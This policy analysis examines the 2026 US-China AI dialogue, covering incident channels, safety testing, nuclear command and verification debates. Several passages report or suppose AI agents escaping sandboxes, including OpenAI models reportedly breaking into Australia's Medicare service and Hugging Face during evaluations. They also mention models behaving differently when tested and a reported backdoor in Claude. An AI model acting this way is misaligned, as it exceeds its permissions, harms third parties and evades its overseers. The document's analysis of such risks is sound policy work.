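Xi has put the position more warmly with Trump. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi told reporters there that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control.

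In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for an "equality-based and orderly multipolar world" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). The next day, he asked APEC's leaders for a "nondiscriminatory" environment for cooperation on innovation (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). Neither speech names the United States or its chip rules, but an audience of officials and executives would easily have inferred both.

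### The rival account of who needed the talks

Chinese commentators argue that it was the Americans, not the Chinese, who came to the talks out of worry. A Global Times commentary of 26 July, quoted by Asia Times (2026), noted that two years earlier the American technology press had barely heard of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, whose models now competed with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. "The United States' panic makes sense," it concluded. In this account, Washington had given up hope of a decisive victory and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

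Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, told readers to expect "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" from the September talks, with no movement on chips. Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections in early November, and that containment would become more obvious afterward.

The forecast has held up fairly well. The September summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel without published thresholds, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules about two weeks after the vote. But Washington has imposed new chip restrictions in most years since 2022, so correctly predicting them is poor evidence about why Trump wanted to talk.

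Researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance found support for the Chinese account in Bessent's interview. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), they argue that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as an equal competitor for the first time. Bessent did speak of "two AI superpowers", but he also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". The researchers quote the second remark and treat it as a way of keeping room to manoeuvre. Their reading depends on giving the first remark more weight than the second, which nothing in the interview requires.

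Both governments may have had reason to worry. Mythos gave Chinese officials a reason to want information about American models, and strong, cheap Chinese models gave American officials a reason to want rules that also bound China. This explanation seems more likely than either country's account, since each account leaves out that country's own fears.

The Chinese account is also hard to reconcile with Yang's earlier statement that strength gives no one the right to set the tone. The Global Times commentary says that China will "earn the standing it deserves" in shaping AI's rules by continuing to develop, which is an argument from strength made by the side that is catching up. If standing has to be earned this way, Bessent and Global Times disagree only about how much of it each country has earned.

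### What "strategic stability" means to each side

In arms control, strategic stability originally meant a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. Both governments adopted the phrase for their relationship in May 2026, but Liu found that they meant different things by it.

In Washington, it usually suggests lowering the risks between rivals. The White House called two new boards, on trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Liu expects the trade board to cover non-sensitive goods and exclude AI and advanced chips.

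The Chinese meaning is wider. At the White House, Xi described it as a relationship with "cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences, and promises of peace". According to Liu's summary, Wang Yi's version includes respect for each side's path of development and for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan. Liu adds that Beijing wants Washington to stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition.

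An incident channel is a good example of strategic stability in the American sense, and Washington can operate one while tightening chip rules every few months. In the Chinese sense, those rules are themselves a breach, because they push competition past its proper limits and obstruct China's development. Under this wider definition, disputes over other subjects can also disrupt the AI talks. At the September meeting, Xi said that careful American handling of Taiwan would lay the foundation for strategic cooperation, so an arms sale to Taiwan could give Beijing grounds to suspend the talks.

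### Status and politics at home

Several writers have made the practical argument for equality, most of them while writing about something other than AI. Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, in *Status Seekers* (2010), argued that China and Russia were more likely to help with global governance if doing so raised their standing. In Liu's reading of the Beijing summit, Xi could likewise make commercial concessions if China got time, predictability and recognition in return. Washington could then offer recognition in exchange for cooperation, which would mean giving up far less than if it offered chips.

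If an American official has announced that China is negotiating because it is behind, any limit that Xi accepts looks to his domestic audience like a surrender, even one that Chinese safety experts had wanted all along. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested a related idea in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), using survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had first explicitly threatened to use force. So a Chinese leader can lose public approval by backing down, even without elections.

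In the same experiments, however, approval rose when the government justified restraint now by pointing to success later. Xi could presumably present a limit on frontier models as patience on the way to leadership, and Chinese state media would help. Domestic politics therefore probably makes it harder for Xi to concede under visible pressure, but not impossible.

Pressure also affects how Chinese officials interpret a safety proposal. The Fudan researchers saw Bessent's plan to spread American values through AI models as a bid to control global norms. Chen went further, arguing that Washington was using the talks to keep other nations permanently at a disadvantage. To someone who believes this, a request to test models before release might be a precaution, or it might be a way to delay Chinese products and learn what they can do. International relations scholars call the resulting cycle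 of suspicion a spiral.

Finally, a country under pressure may decide to rely less on the other side. The Fudan researchers give the example of Nvidia's H200 chip. Washington had reportedly approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, on condition that the US government took a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. The researchers say that accepting could have amounted to recognising American authority over the supply chain. Nvidia had delivered no chips by late May. Pride may explain this, but so may Beijing's wish to protect its own chipmakers, which already supplied more than 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI accelerators in 2025. China had been trying to replace foreign technology for years before these controls, and politer American language would not have stopped that effort.

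The argument has a modest version and a more demanding one. In the modest version, Washington keeps its lead and its controls but stops advertising them as the reason for talks, much as Bessent did in his November speech. In the more demanding version, it also lifts the controls, as the Chinese documents call for. Evidence that boasting does harm supports the modest version but doesn't show whether lifting the controls would help.

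### Equality as a tactic, and China's treatment of weaker states

A country that is behind has an obvious interest in talks that ignore who is ahead. Equal rights to develop AI would in practice mean the leader gives up its controls without the follower giving up anything comparable. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue, which ties equal rights to a specific American concession.

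Beijing also seems able to press the demand or drop it. In 2021 Wang protested in front of the cameras about sanctions announced on the eve of a meeting. In 2026 the new American chip rules came three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks contains no complaint about them. Xi had raised export controls with Biden at Woodside, so Chinese leaders do not leave the subject to their subordinates.

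One reply is that China has listed equality and mutual benefit among its foreign policy principles since the 1950s, long before the rivalry over AI. But China could sincerely want equality and also use the word as a bargaining tactic, and the principle's age does not show which motive matters more in a given negotiation. A stronger reply is that the motive makes little difference. If Beijing concedes more when Washington treats it as an equal, Washington gains by doing so, whether Chinese leaders resent unequal treatment or only use the complaint as leverage. There is little evidence on whether Beijing does concede more. The White House added "respect" to its description of the relationship at the same summit that produced the incident channel, but one coincidence cannot show that the word won any concession.

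China's dealings with smaller countries are harder to defend. Its delegation said at Anchorage that the strong should not bully the weak. Eleven years earlier Yang, then foreign minister, had told Southeast Asian governments in Hanoi that China was a big country and others were small, and "that's just a fact". In 2020 Beijing put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Chinese officials said Australia had been dumping the goods, but given the timing, few people outside China believed them. When Blinken raised the coercion of allies, Wang answered that each relationship had its own problems and asked, "Who is coercing whom?"

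Xi says that two major countries have the capability and the responsibility to manage AI, so the equality on offer in the bilateral talks is only between the United States and China. Liu warns that Washington and Beijing may settle technology controls without consulting allies. The new organisation in Shanghai does give smaller states a seat, and its voting rules and budget will show how much influence they have there.

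None of this refutes the practical argument, which is a prediction about what Beijing will agree to, whether or not it follows its own principle. But it weakens the moral claim that Washington owes China equal treatment because China treats everyone else as an equal. It is also a reason to look closely at what "respect" covers. Using the word in a fact sheet required almost nothing of the United States. Respecting China's core interests, as Wang defines them, would require changes in American policy on Taiwan, which no administration is likely to make for the sake of an AI agreement.

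## The case for a narrow safety channel kept apart from the rivalry

Some specialists in both countries think the two governments can discuss AI safety without settling who is ahead or who deserves respect. If an American AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, damaged a Chinese power grid by accident and Beijing mistook the accident for an attack, both countries would be worse off, whichever had the better models. That gives each government enough reason to discuss such risks.

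MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give the clearest version of this view in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical officials to meet regularly and compare how they find and reduce a few specific dangers: cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. They insist that these meetings should not be negotiations. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the approach "parallel" action, meaning that each side adopts a safeguard because it wants to, whatever the other side does. A government that follows this rule cannot offer its safety measures in exchange for concessions or withhold them until it gets concessions.

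MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or change them. Leaving out access is a real loss for Beijing. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, but none was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

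The idea appeals to some people who want to be tough on China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls and also supports safety talks that leave those controls alone. But McGuire hopes the talks will put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, the kind of bargain MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, gave a different reason to talk at an Asia Society event on 9 July 2026. She said that talking shows Washington where China is going with AI and what has failed there, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Without contact, she added, the US would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument doesn't depend on a lead or on parity, but it is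 hardly separate from the rivalry, and a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to say less.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a Brookings Institution discussion held on 6 October. Sheehan expected the best near-term result to fall between cooperation and unrestrained competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, thought arms control was the wrong model for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently.

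### How far the two countries worry about the same things

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared what each country's government and companies had written about AI. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. Government agencies issued 20 of the documents and companies issued 16. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side said at home.

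The researchers began with AGORA, a list of AI risks and policies compiled at Georgetown University, and added categories of their own, including one for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They then went through each document line by line and tagged every relevant passage, 241 in the Chinese documents and 189 in the American ones. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled their differences by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

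| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users told too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
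| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The strong agreement is mostly about ordinary product quality, which hardly needs a presidential summit. The subjects Bessent and the Chinese negotiators have raised fall mainly in the middle row. For example, both countries wanted developers to test models before release, but they wanted them to test for different things. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration wanted tests of whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than the internet already did. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in one version of a safety standard, then removed the mention from a later draft.

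The study has several limits. It covers about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. The researchers did not formally measure inter-coder reliability, which is how often different people tag the same passage the same way. Its analysis of the American side relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

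The gap on dangerous capabilities has probably narrowed since 2024. According to the Asia Society analysts, China's AI Safety Governance Framework now lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up government tests of frontier models, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The study is still a useful guide to the subjects, but its ratings describe the situation in spring 2024.

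### What unofficial talks have contributed

Scientists have gone further than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between researchers from both countries, first produced a statement at Ditchley calling for coordinated global action. In their 2024 Beijing statement, participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, christian.r, 2024) and proposed red lines against AI systems that replicate on their own or deceive regulators. Participants in such meetings are already worried about these risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their governments think.

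The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has stayed closer to government. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says the dialogue's first five years laid the groundwork for the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings is assessing its own work, but the order of events fits the claim. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant acknowledges that the state of US–China relations has made the dialogue harder, and says both countries are clearly worried about malicious use by non-state actors.

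Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the dialogue's most specific recent proposals, which came out in September, shortly before the official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises them. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals at that point.

### Warning of incidents

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a design for an incident channel. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property so seriously that it calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The two governments would exchange technical facts about malfunctions, theft by third parties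 and loss of control, but would not use the channel to assign blame or discuss attacks by either state. Notification would be voluntary, and officials would exchange routine messages so that the line still worked in an emergency.

Companies might prefer to keep quiet for two reasons. A warning would reveal that a developer had failed, and perhaps what its model could do. It would also have to describe the flaw the model had exploited in enough detail for the recipient to fix it, and the recipient could use that information to exploit the same flaw elsewhere.

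A government cannot tell whether the other side is withholding warnings or has nothing to report. If an AI agent crosses the border, it may leave traces in the victim's systems, and the victim's government can then ask why it wasn't warned. An incident that stays within one country, such as the theft of a model's parameters from a company's computers, leaves the other government no such evidence. If notification is voluntary, a government that stays silent breaks no rule. The Chinese negotiators want to settle what happens when a government fails to report, which suggests that they want something firmer than Elmgren and Koh do.

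The two presidents have agreed to set up a channel, but nobody has published a procedure for it. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for AI incidents related to national security. That category is narrower than the "AI-related incidents" in the Chinese announcement.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose supplementing the channel with a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' maritime safety talks. Officials would use it to agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. Chan's selective sharing would fit into such a forum. This sharing would help both sides learn from past failures but would not give timely warning of a new one.

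### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

Chan proposes two kinds of exchange in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The first is common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests a model should refuse. Otherwise criminals can look for the most permissive model in either country, a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The second is information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and the models' answers.

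Sharing guidelines would reveal little, since anyone can already see what a public model refuses. Examples of misuse are more sensitive because they show how a company detects it and what its model provided before the company noticed. Names of the people responsible are even harder to share because the two governments do not always agree on who is a criminal.

For models available to the public, either side could check compliance by sending the agreed prompts and counting the refusals. This check works much less well for open-weight models, because users can download a model and remove its safeguards. China's leading developers mostly publish open-weight models, so a common standard would constrain users of closed American models more than users of Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to stop publishing them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such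 pressure would also be awkward for Washington, which encourages open models at home.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out in the same collection that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors monitor nuclear weapons. Countries have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon still supports Chan's proposals, but doubts they will be enough while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other.

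The Asia Society analysts think weapons misuse may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to have these weapons. They consider cyber more sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and Chinese distillation of American models (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). Yet a model's ability to hack is what led to the talks.

The only known commitment in this area is the protocol on best practices that Bessent announced in May. He expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first reported meeting took place about 18 weeks later. By early December neither government had published a protocol.

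### Human control of nuclear and major military decisions

Here the two sides would mainly exchange promises and definitions. Jiang wants both countries to rule out letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson would add a promise that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since they could otherwise both use the phrase while giving machines very different amounts of freedom. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang says that defining it will take more research on how armed forces actually use AI.

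MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model for the whole dialogue. They say each side already wanted to keep humans in charge, and diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Bessent's remark that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition" fits this explanation, as does the lack of any known concession in return.

A country can make a promise while revealing almost nothing about its forces, but letting others check it could reveal a great deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other networks and sensors feed into the wider nuclear enterprise. An inspector looking for AI would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has, which neither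 is likely to allow.

Software can also narrow a commander's choices without making the final decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute noted in February that both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into nuclear-related systems even as they agreed on human control. The two can coexist, because a human can approve a launch based on a warning that a machine assembled.

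Bessent's wording for the Shenzhen understanding, as AsiaOne quotes it, leaves a similar loophole. If a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, a general could give the order and then let an AI system choose the targets. Bessent's other version, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, would rule that out. Only the 2024 nuclear commitment appears in both governments' texts.

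### Exchanging methods for testing models

At the Brookings discussion, Sheehan suggested comparing tests for loss of control. A model may behave differently once it recognises that someone is testing it, and a capable enough agent may escape its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run it. Neither country gains a usable weapon from a model that its own engineers cannot control, so this is a safer topic for cooperation than most. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe arguing for cooperation on loss of control during an unofficial visit to China about two weeks before the May summit.

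Hacking tests are more dangerous to share. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that even in unofficial talks, scientists may spread knowledge that makes dual-use systems more capable. Under the June executive order, US security agencies will keep their cyber benchmark classified. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. American officials could tell China their general approach to testing but would have to withhold many of the questions and thresholds.

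The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. In June, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations while the new order took effect. China has no counterpart with clear authority, so it's unclear who there would receive American testing methods or could share Chinese ones.

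Each side would know whether it had received the promised documents, but not whether the other had withheld its best tests or used the ones it shared. For published models, either side could at least rerun the tests and compare results. So far, only the American side has publicly said it expects such an exchange.

### An incident, step by step

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its sandbox and enters a Chinese electricity company's network. Similar breaches have already happened elsewhere. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using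 them for defence, so the team turned to an open Chinese model.

The electricity company's case would go roughly as follows.

1. Someone notices. The American company may see the agent's activity in its own logs, or the Chinese company may see strange traffic on its network. If the Americans see it first, the company has to tell Washington before Washington can tell Beijing. Elmgren and Koh describe domestic incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries. *Undefined: which companies must report, to whom and how quickly.*

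2. Officials decide whether it is serious enough. By Elmgren and Koh's definition, an agent that copied a few billing records would probably not qualify, while one that began switching off substations would. The awkward case is an agent that has reached the controls but has not touched them. A warning would do the most good at that point, when there is still no damage to report. *Undefined: the threshold, and whether an agent of ordinary ability can cause an "SI incident".*

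3. One government calls the other. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, so Washington would call. If the American company had built its agent on a Chinese open-weight model, however, each government could say that the model was the other's. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and cyberspace administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would begin more simply, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Officials could not rely on the existing defence telephone link, which needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. *Undefined: who staffs the channel, and whether China could use it to ask about an American agent it had found.*

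4. The caller explains what has happened. Jiang thinks the caller should be able to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hour the third description may be the only honest one, because the company may not yet know whether its agent malfunctioned or somebody hijacked it. The Americans could also give the network addresses the agent is using and the time at which the company expects to shut it down. A government that had ordered an attack might tell the same story, so the Chinese need something they can check, such as whether the traffic stops on time. *Undefined: what a warning must contain, and how much technical detail the sender can hold back.*

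5. The other side responds. Chinese engineers cut off the affected systems while officials decide whether to believe the call. If defensive software has already struck back at American computers, Washington faces the same question in reverse. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. The agent will not wait for that. *Undefined: whether the recipient must acknowledge the warning, whether either side should hold off retaliating, and who reviews the case afterwards.*

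In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed way to respond, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. The two governments can settle most of these details without deciding anything about chips.

### Whether any AI subject stays apart from the rivalry

The record gives some reason to doubt that a safety channel can stay separate. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials used a meeting on AI risk to protest against American restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials. If they are right, it would help if China sent engineers. But Beijing chose its delegation, and trade negotiators now run the talks and have their own reasons to raise export controls.

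Xiao describes how distrust has spread to security. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier, Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on them. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model from internal use. A safety channel should carry notices of flaws in widely used models, but when such a notice arrives during a quarrel over sanctions, the recipient has trouble telling a warning from a commercial attack.

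Some supporters of cooperation attach conditions. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, which would make progress on safety depend partly on American trade policy. Qi Haotian, in the essays on non-state actors, says safety measures must be compatible with development and should not widen global technology gaps. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that governments must not use safety as a tool for the "denial of technology". People who hold these views will find it hard to accept a limit on capable models as purely technical.

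The best reply is that a safety channel can work even if everyone involved is thinking about the rivalry, provided neither government gains by withholding cooperation to win concessions. Elmgren and Koh argue that China has less reason to demand concessions for joining if both sides see roughly the same risk. In the electricity example, Washington would want to make the call for its own protection, because Beijing might otherwise treat an accident as an attack. The same reasoning applies to human control of nuclear weapons, which each side wants for its own forces. It is weaker for sharing testing methods, because the side that shares them may get nothing back.

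Governments sometimes cut off a useful channel to show anger, and Chinese officials have let American crisis calls go unanswered. Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to suffer in a dispute. That might help, but no arrangement can make the other side answer. The Shenzhen summit survived the new American chip rules. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that officials would answer an AI alert during a crisis over Taiwan.

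The publicised escapes so far have involved American agents, so Washington may well have to make more of the early calls. The United States, which holds the lead, would then have the greater need for the other side to answer and believe its warnings. If Chinese agents became as capable and began to escape too, Washington would also want the channel so that it could receive warnings from Beijing.

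## The case that the talks cost too much or ask too little

Two groups of American critics object to even a modest incident channel. China hawks think talks give Beijing time, information and a reason to ask for chips, in return for promises that nobody can check. Others, who fear the technology more than they fear China, object that both countries can keep building increasingly dangerous systems while they work out how to warn each other about them.

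### The hawkish objection

When Bessent announced the dialogue in May, senators' reactions crossed party lines, according to Semafor. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

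McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, makes the most detailed objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing treats safety talks mainly as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He points to China's complaints at Geneva about chip controls, and expects talks now to go little better because he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing a model. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline.

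Some supporters of talks share his view on chips. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. A column carried by Jewish World Review agrees, and gives a reason to doubt what America would get in return: only five of China's ten leading model developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Beijing could improve that record without American chips.

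On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) also reports the White House's reply that its export controls are the most rigorous in modern history. Schumer and Warren were criticizing chip sales, not the AI dialogue, and no public evidence shows that the dialogue caused any sale.

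Talks could also lead America to make concessions on Taiwan. After the Beijing summit, Washington paused a $14 billion arms sale to the island, and Trump called such sales a "very good negotiating chip", according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026). The acting navy secretary had blamed the pause on a need for munitions elsewhere. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis of the summit for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warns that Beijing could ask for delays in arms sales in return for meetings. But Harding mentions AI only in passing, does not discuss the AI dialogue, and concludes that Washington got its May trade deals without compromising national security. So far there is no evidence that the AI talks have led to concessions on Taiwan.

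The objection that promises cannot be checked is stronger. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the free-market R Street Institute wrote the week before the Beijing summit, advises the US government to talk but sign nothing. It gives two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and the other powers had spent years planning their navies around those limits when Japan renounced the treaty in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI treaty could fail in either way, because outsiders cannot tell whether a research programme obeys the rules.

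The naval example is the weaker of the two. Battleships are hard to hide, and Japan gave two years' notice, so its rivals had some warning. The germ-weapons case is much closer to AI, but that convention had no inspectors, so its failure supports adding inspections as much as it supports refusing to sign.

McGuire also says that any agreement today would be "impossible to verify". He proposes "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the loopholes in its chip controls until its lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then keep an agreement because it would fear detection and reprisal by a country with superior models. So he thinks verification is possible in principle, but only with a bigger American lead, though he does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre.

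McGuire would accept a dialogue confined to safety, and R Street would accept a crisis line. But they oppose making concessions to get talks, or signing any limits the talks produce.

### The case for verified limits

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and 16 colleagues called for a formal agreement on guardrails and on global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. The September summit produced no such standards.

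Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley wants governments to be able to go further. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they will still be able to stop dangerous AI development if they one day decide they must. Under the system he describes, governments would ban training runs above an agreed amount of computing power, move large collections of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the ban easier to evade. Each government would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

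The system concentrates on training because training is easier to find. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once a model exists, its developer cannot prove to another government that it has deleted every copy. From Barnett's point of view, the main weakness of an incident channel is that officials would use it after somebody had built the model and something had gone wrong, when the most reliable chance to contain the danger had passed.

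R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, something that inspectors can count. Barnett's answer, in effect, is to count chips. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Assuming the same chips and training time, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate, and about 28 at the fast one. Inspectors could probably find 11,000 chips in one place, but they would have little hope of finding 28.

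That is why Barnett thinks delay is dangerous and would restrict some research as well, though research is harder to police than hardware. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including further progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. But he classes states' refusal to accept inspection as reversible. The two governments might therefore spend years building enough trust to allow inspections, and by then inspections might no longer work.

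Barnett wants governments to begin by locating existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, and requiring companies to report what their models can do, rather than by halting development now. He suggests that Washington and Beijing tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. The two sides have mentioned neither exchange in their public statements about the agenda.

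Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or create AI that escapes human control. But they doubt that states would accept the monitoring that limits require, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let superintelligence run on ordinary hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, and would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. As a precedent, they cite America's decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed would be a small step in this direction.

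Rendall and colleagues would reject maximum pressure. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could start one. McGuire, however, points to chip smuggling and Chinese distillation of American models. Both could be right, since a country can work hard to close a commercial gap without racing to superintelligence. If so, much tighter controls might persuade Beijing to start racing.

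Barnett and the hawks have different aims but support similar policies on chips. A bill by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require location tracking on advanced chips, and Barnett wants tracking that nobody can switch off. Barnett also supports export controls on chipmaking equipment, because fewer factories are easier to monitor. But a verified limit would have to cover China's own chips too, and Beijing is unlikely to welcome tracking that it first encountered as an American restriction. The Chinese government has already objected to the chip bills before Congress.

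### The predictions and the record so far

McGuire's essay contains several forecasts, and R Street's contains a warning that is effectively a forecast. The two papers on restraint and racing make no forecast about this dialogue, but Barnett's argument implies that warnings and exchanges of practice will not slow development.

| Prediction | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China will use AI talks to seek looser chip controls (McGuire) | Chip controls reportedly stayed out of the May and September talks; Washington tightened them in November |
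| China will refuse limits that slow its AI development (McGuire) | Neither government has announced a limit or publicly proposed one |
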